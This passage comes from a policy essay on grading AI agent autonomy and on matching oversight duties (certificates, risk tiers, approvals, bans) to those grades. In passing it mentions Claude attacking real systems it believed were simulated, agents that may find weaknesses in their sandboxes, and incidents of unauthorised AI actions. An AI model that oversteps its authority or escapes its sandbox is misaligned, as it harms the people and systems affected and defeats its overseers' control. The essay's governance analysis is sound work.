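The Red Cross and the US agree on how to identify an autonomous weapon but differ on what duties should follow. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest by target, place, duration and scale. US policy has no such ban and requires a review instead.

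### Scoring robots, and a case against levels

Neither definition gives a weapon a score. NIST led an earlier, more ambitious attempt to score unmanned vehicles, starting in 2003. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, scores mission complexity, environmental difficulty and the system's independence from humans. A robot that crosses an empty field alone scores high on independence and low on the other two. A robot that searches a collapsed building with occasional advice could score higher overall.

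To use the full framework, an evaluator breaks the mission into subtasks, scores them on a set of metrics, then weights and combines the results. A summary version places systems on a scale from 0 to 10. A robot has no single level apart from its mission and surroundings, and the framework reflected this early on. But combining the scores raises the same weighting problem as adding up Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. No law seems to rely on the framework.

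In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that years of debate over definitions had wasted time and money. More fundamentally, the board objected that levels treat autonomy as a component of the machine, when the important issue is how the machine and its operators share the work. A mission also involves many functions, which can be at different levels at once and change levels from one phase to the next.

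A surveillance drone may fly its own route while a crew decides what to film. If the radio link fails, the drone also decides when to turn back. It has no single level of autonomy during the flight, and an average of its levels wouldn't describe any part of the flight. The board proposed that designers ask which decisions to give the computer at each stage of a mission and for each user, since a pilot and a commander need different things from the same drone, and that they examine the trade-offs explicitly.

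This advice makes sense for designers, who can study a mission in detail. A regulator needs a rule that applies to machines nobody has built yet, and the board's method doesn't produce one. Four months after the report, the Pentagon issued the first version of its weapons directive, which used categories. The board's objection is weaker against these categories because they concern only how a weapon selects and engages targets, not how it navigates or communicates.

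### What a software agent lacks

Vehicle and weapons rules have been workable mainly because they cover one task at a time. Lawyers and engineers agree on what driving is, even when they argue over whether a driver is supervising. A general-purpose software agent might both research a market and pay invoices. Its autonomy level for one job is weak evidence of its level for the other, and a single level for the whole product would have the flaw that the Defense Science Board described.

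The rules also assume a defined operating domain. Regulation 157 specifies the type of road and the maximum speed, and a car can usually detect when it is about to leave those conditions. An agent with a web browser may reach almost any site, and it may not recognise what environment it is in, as when Claude attacked real systems after its instructions described a simulation.

Fallback is more complicated. A car can stop, and a weapon can break off its attack. Many software agents can pause more easily than either, because a half-finished report can wait overnight, whereas a car at 130 km/h has to act within seconds. But an agent that halts while moving customer records between databases may leave both copies incomplete, and one that is running a chemical plant can't safely stop. Unlike a car approved under Regulation 157, an agent that asks for help also often has no way to check that someone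 is available to respond.

Companies can supply what is missing by building narrower products. A refund agent might handle only refunds of up to £50 on one shop's orders and pass everything else to a clerk. It would have one task, a domain that software can check and a fallback that does customers little harm beyond a delay. A regulator could write a test for that agent much as the UN did for lane keeping. The nearest equivalent for a general-purpose agent built on the same model would be to classify each feature separately, as SAE does, with payments in one category and web research in another.

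## Matching oversight to a measured level

An agent's grade has no effect until someone attaches duties to it. Article 14(3) of the EU's AI Act calls for oversight that matches a system's autonomy, but doesn't say which duties belong to which level. Several proposals try to fill that gap. Some base a company's duties on the grade alone, while others treat autonomy as one of about ten factors.

### A different duty for each dimension

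Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attach a different duty to each dimension of an agentic profile. Autonomy determines how closely people watch the agent. Periodic review may be enough at level 1, while an agent at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines the safety requirements. These can be basic for an agent in a simulation but should include an impact assessment for one that controls a vehicle or critical infrastructure.

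The complexity of an agent's goals affects how evaluators can check that it is doing what people want. They can compare a summarising agent's output with summaries that people wrote. But a long plan that trades off several aims may be too hard for a person to judge directly, so evaluators might have to split the judgement into layers or examine the model's internal workings. An agent's generality determines whether one sector's rules are enough to govern it.

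Under this scheme, a Waymo car (autonomy 4, efficacy 4, generality 2) would need continuous monitoring and an impact assessment, and a road safety authority could write most of the rules for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one level lower on both autonomy and efficacy but works in more domains, so no single sector's regulator could cover it.

Nobody has to add up the scores, so nobody has to choose weights for them. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe duties only for low and high scores. Claude's autonomy score of 3 is neither, so its deployer would have to guess at a level of monitoring between periodic and continuous.

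### Certificates that cap an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A research agent certified for level 3, for example, would have to consult its user as it works.

To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will stay at or below a certain level of autonomy. It is modeled on the safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Both set out the conditions the system must meet, argue that it meets them and give the evidence. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. It runs its own private tests and issues the certificate if the agent behaves as the case describes.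 Otherwise it asks the developer for a better agent or a better case.

The developer has to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or environment change. A new tool for editing a database, for example, creates new situations where the agent might need approval. Renewal can be quick if the change is small.

Feng and colleagues also expect certificates to help developers and evaluators. Evaluators could concentrate on long-term planning in agents certified at levels 4 and 5, and on how well agents at levels 2 and 3 judge when to ask for feedback. Developers could read the certificates before combining agents into a team. Level 1 agents would all wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that the team would be hard to steer or debug.

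It is hard to prove that an agent will never go above its level. An agent that asks for permission in 50 tests may not ask in the next one. To be 95% confident that it fails to ask in fewer than 1% of runs, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure, under conditions close to real use. A limit enforced by software is much easier to certify. For example, an inspector can check that a payment tool won't run without an approval.

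Even then, a certificate covers only the agent's behavior. It can guarantee that a level 4 agent asks for approval, but not that anyone reads the request. Developers who can choose among commercial certifiers will also have a reason to pick a lenient one, a problem Feng and colleagues don't discuss.

### Twelve scores and three tiers

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* is closer to something a company could use tomorrow. A reviewer scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and how many systems the agent can reach. The reviewer also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. A rule then turns the answers into a tier:

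- Tier 1 (low risk) requires a score of 1 on every dimension and an average below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk) applies if the highest score is 2 or the average is at least 1.5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 also moves a borderline agent up to this tier.
- Tier 3 (high risk) applies if any score is 3 or the autonomy level is 5.

Tier 1 controls include documentation, basic human checks and audit logs. Tier 2 adds measures such as a kill switch and closer monitoring. Examples at Tier 3 include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the company's board may have to approve the agent.

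The average never affects the result, because an average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3. For the same reason, it is unclear what a "borderline" agent would be. Apart from the rule about autonomy level 5, an agent's tier is its highest score.

A highest-score rule with twelve dimensions puts almost every possible combination of scores in the top tier. Of the 531,441 combinations, one leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the other 99.2% lead to Tier 3. Real agents won't be spread evenly across the combinations, but the framework's seven worked examples show the same tendency, with four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Even a code-completion tool that only makes suggestions is in Tier 2, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. A separate table in the framework gives Tier 1 as the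 expected tier for such tools.

Surprisingly, the example of a decision support system that only gives advice is in Tier 3, because some of these systems handle regulated data, while the example of an agent that makes payments is in Tier 2. The agent's placement depends on a score of 1 for "action authority", which the scoring guide reserves for read-only or advisory systems. Systems with full authority to carry out transactions should score 3 under the guide, and a reviewer who applied it literally to a payments agent with that authority would put the agent in Tier 3.

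The framework's rationale for the rule is that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. That is a good argument against averaging. But if most agents with real responsibilities end up in the top tier, companies will face much the same duties for all of them, and the scheme will do little to make oversight proportionate.

### Guidance from Singapore and Britain

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

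IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a combination of how likely something is to go wrong and how bad it would be. Autonomy affects the likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a set procedure. Task complexity also affects it, as does contact with outside systems, which exposes the agent to attack. Severity depends on other factors, such as what data the agent can see and whether anyone can undo its actions. The framework doesn't assign points to these factors or give a formula for combining them.

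In one of its case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. The company scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, went into a tier where the agent acts after the employee who raised the ticket confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

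Dayos graded the tasks and used the grades to set the agent's autonomy, rather than starting with the agent's autonomy and then looking up the duties. The grades can still be disputed. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if an agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover the files the impostor has copied.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC also starts with the task, asking organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose controls. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, describes three grades, with a human in, on or out of the loop, and says controls should get stronger as the agent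 acts more freely.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends that higher-risk agents run in a sandbox and, where possible, have no network connections by default. Each agent should have its own identity and, ideally, short-lived credentials. Named people should be responsible for its operation and able to halt it immediately. The agency warns organisations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model, and adds that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox. The advice should help a security team, but the three grades are too broad for a legal duty, because an agent that pays a thousand invoices and one that sorts photographs could both fall into the same grade, with a human out of the loop.

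### What the argument for graded oversight assumes

All these proposals rest on an argument that stricter oversight at higher grades will prevent harm where harm is most likely, without burdening everyone else. The argument has four premises:

- Reviewers can assign grades reliably.
- Other things equal, a higher grade means more risk.
- Known oversight measures reduce that risk.
- A grade stays true until the next review.

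There is little evidence that these ratings are reliable, and the raters of the AutoGen applications agreed least on what an agent can do. TrustX acknowledges that users may interpret its scoring guide differently, and because the highest score sets the tier, a single score that is too high can put an agent in the wrong one. Suppose an agent deserves a 2 on all twelve dimensions, and a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, so nearly half of reviews would put the agent in the wrong tier.

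Regulators could improve reliability by asking about facts instead of impressions. Two inspectors are more likely to agree on whether an agent can send a payment without approval than on whether its decisions have "domain or function-level" scope, a judgment required by one of the TrustX dimensions. But the factual question covers less, and a scheme made up only of such questions could miss risks that nobody thought to list.

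The link between grades and risk is stronger when all else is equal. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarises the NCSC as saying that risks increase as autonomy grows. This is plausible for two versions of the same agent. If a company removes a competent reviewer and changes nothing else, some mistakes that the reviewer would have caught will get through.

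Regulators, though, mostly have to compare different agents doing different work. Anthropic's usage data showed that highly autonomous work, such as automated health checks on computer systems, can carry very little risk. IMDA's split between likelihood and severity helps explain this. Doubling the error rate matters little if each error means a meeting on the wrong day. A company can therefore use an autonomy grade to tell whether a change to its own agent adds risk, but the grade may be a poor way for a regulator to choose which of two companies to inspect.

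### When more approvals lose more money

Whether oversight reduces risk depends on how well people do it. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay 1,000 invoices a month, 800 averaging 150 euros and 200 averaging 1,400 euros. The agent gets 1% of payments wrong, whatever their size, and each mistake loses the whole payment.

The small invoices come to 120,000 euros and the large ones to 280,000. With no review, the company can expect to lose 1% of each, or 1,200 + 2,800 = 4,000 euros a month. A human who reviews every payment and catches 90% of the errors cuts the loss to 400 euros. But a person who has to approve 1,000 payments, nearly all of them correct, may get tired and stop looking closely. If the tired reviewer catches only 30% of the errors, the loss rises to 2,800 euros.

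The company could instead have someone review only the 200 large payments. If that person catches 90% of the errors among them, the company loses 280 euros on large invoices and the full 1,200 on small ones, a total of 1,480 euros. The last column of the table adds a cost of one euro for each review.

| Setup | Payments reviewed | Expected monthly loss (euros) | Loss plus cost of review (euros) |
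|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every payment | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Tired review of every payment | 1,000 | 2,800 | 3,800 |
| Careful review of large payments only | 200 | 1,480 | 1,680 |
| No review | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The setup with 1,000 approvals by tired reviewers loses almost twice as much as the one with 200 careful approvals. But a scale that counts approvals would give the first setup a lower autonomy grade, so a rule based on that scale would put stricter duties on the safer company.

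Reviewing every payment loses less than reviewing only the large ones if the reviewer catches more than 63% of errors, since 4,000 × (1 − 0.63) = 1,480. With a careful reviewer, the 800 extra reviews save 1,080 euros, or 1.35 euros each. If a review costs more than that, the company does better to let the small payments through without review.

These figures are invented, and the result assumes that someone with 200 payments to check stays more alert than someone with 1,000. Psychological research on automation bias makes that seem likely, but the size of the difference will vary between workplaces. The arithmetic also leaves out a weakness of the selective setup. A dishonest supplier who knows the threshold could split a false invoice for 1,400 euros into ten for 140, so the company would need to limit the total it pays each supplier without review.

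The example shows that requiring more approvals can increase losses, and that a regulator needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches. It doesn't refute the premise that more autonomy means more risk, because the reviewer's attention changes along with the number of approvals.

IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate might mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping. In the invoice case, the agent makes about ten mistakes a month, of which a careful reviewer rejects nine and a tired one rejects three. But three rejections could also mean that the agent has improved and made only three or four mistakes. The company can't tell which without a separate estimate of the error rate. Response times help a little more, since a reviewer who approves an invoice in half a second can't have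 read it. Planting known errors among the payments would test reviewers more directly.

IMDA also suggests that companies keep approval requests short and make the risk clear. Companies can also ask for a written reason before someone approves a high-risk action. Requiring one for every 150-euro payment would probably make reviewers more tired, but requiring one for each unusually large payment might keep them alert.

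Measures that don't depend on a person's attention avoid this problem. A spending limit in the payment software works as well on the thousandth invoice as on the first. IMDA therefore prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in a prompt, and recommends more monitoring or human review where the limits are less reliable.

### Grades that go out of date

A grade describes an agent at the time of the review, and agents change often. TrustX calls its result a static snapshot and tells companies to reassess an agent after any significant change to its capabilities, tools or deployment. Feng and colleagues' renewal rule has much the same trigger. The NCSC goes somewhat further and recommends regular checks on whether an agent's autonomy is still in proportion to the risk the organisation is willing to take.

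Renewing a grade only after technical changes misses changes in how people use the agent. More experienced Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval more often. Within a year, a company's staff could go from approving every action to approving almost none, while the agent keeps the same model, tools and certificate. Its exercised autonomy would have risen a great deal without any change in its permitted autonomy, as the certificate defines it.

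Deployers could address this by triggering a new review when usage changes, for example if the share of actions that a person approves falls by half. This would require logs that regulators can trust, and it would still not detect when people approve actions without reading them.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a change to an agent. This is hard because an agent that stores what it learns can behave differently in June than it did in January, even if no one has updated it. If every new memory counted as a change, the agent would constantly need a new grade, so regulators would probably have to combine fixed review dates with a list of changes that always require regrading.

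### Duties without a grade

A regulator could base duties on how agents are used instead of grading them. The AI Act does this for hiring and credit, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel see sector rules as a useful complement to risk-based rules, since a classroom assistant and a self-driving car can harm people in different ways. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also considers whether a task needs an agent at all, and suggests that organisations look at other options for repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. The directorate's official summary (2026) advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks.

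Inspectors will probably disagree less about what an agent is used for than about how autonomous it is, because use is easier to observe. But a category such as "paying invoices" covers both an agent that drafts payments for a clerk and one that sends them. Classifying by use is also harder for general-purpose agents, which might both pay invoices and screen job applicants.

Duties could instead apply to single actions, whichever agent takes them. IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. Software can enforce such a rule when an agent tries to act, and the rule would cover the general-purpose agent in both of its jobs. The company that reviews only large invoices is applying a version of this rule.

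Someone still has to sort the actions by reversibility, which is harder to judge than it looks. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the agent then discloses what it read, nobody can take the information back. Small mistakes can also build up over many steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little stock. Each order might be small enough to go through without approval. A rule for single actions therefore needs limits on totals and some monitoring of the whole sequence.

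Another possible trigger is capability. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, associated even "low-level autonomous capabilities" with significantly higher risk. Developers can test capability before release, when nobody yet knows how customers will use the model, so it is a sensible trigger for duties such as protecting the model from theft. It is less useful for deciding how closely to supervise a particular agent, because very different products can run on the same model.

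Feng and colleagues object that such thresholds overlook agents that need only a click of approval. This is a reason to make capability tests more detailed, but it doesn't show that regulators should replace them with autonomy grades.

These triggers can be combined. A capability threshold could apply to a model's developer, rules for particular uses could apply to the company that deploys it, and approval requirements could apply to the model's most consequential actions. An autonomy grade would then be used for a smaller decision, such as how often the deployer has to audit its logs. An error in the grade would do less damage, because the other duties would still apply.

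### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues propose a simpler rule for the top of the scale: developers should not build fully autonomous agents. One of their reasons is that a system able to write and run its own code can do things its developers never foresaw. To show the value of human control, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found it was wrong.

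Some of the replies accept most of this. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, like Feng and colleagues, make exceptions, chiefly for agents that can't affect the outside world. A developer who relied on such an exception would have to show that the agent's environment is closed. That is harder if agents can find weaknesses in their sandboxes, as the NCSC warns.

TrustX instead criticises the paper for arguing against a course of action without providing a repeatable way to classify agents. A ban needs such a method because inspectors have to recognise the agents it covers. Read literally, Mitchell and colleagues' highest level would include many coding agents already in use, even those that work in a sandbox while a programmer watches, but would exclude an agent that pays invoices all night through a fixed set of tools. A ban would therefore need a narrower description, such as systems that can run new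 code outside a sealed environment without anyone able to stop them.

A ban is also useful only if the human control it preserves can catch mistakes. In 1980 people had other warning systems to compare with the computers' report, and a strong reason to check. A clerk approving the nine-hundredth invoice of the month, with only the agent's summary to go on, has neither. If a law required a human in the loop but didn't require that the person have enough time and information to catch mistakes, companies could comply by giving reviewers the same conditions as this clerk.

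A ban's main advantage is that it needs only one threshold. Reviewers who can't agree on whether an agent is at level 3 or level 4 might still agree on whether anyone can stop it, and a company can't avoid the rule by adding a few approval steps. For agents that could do catastrophic damage, this simplicity may be worth losing some useful products. For an agent that can lose at most a few thousand euros a month, spending limits and selective review could reduce the risk while giving up much less.
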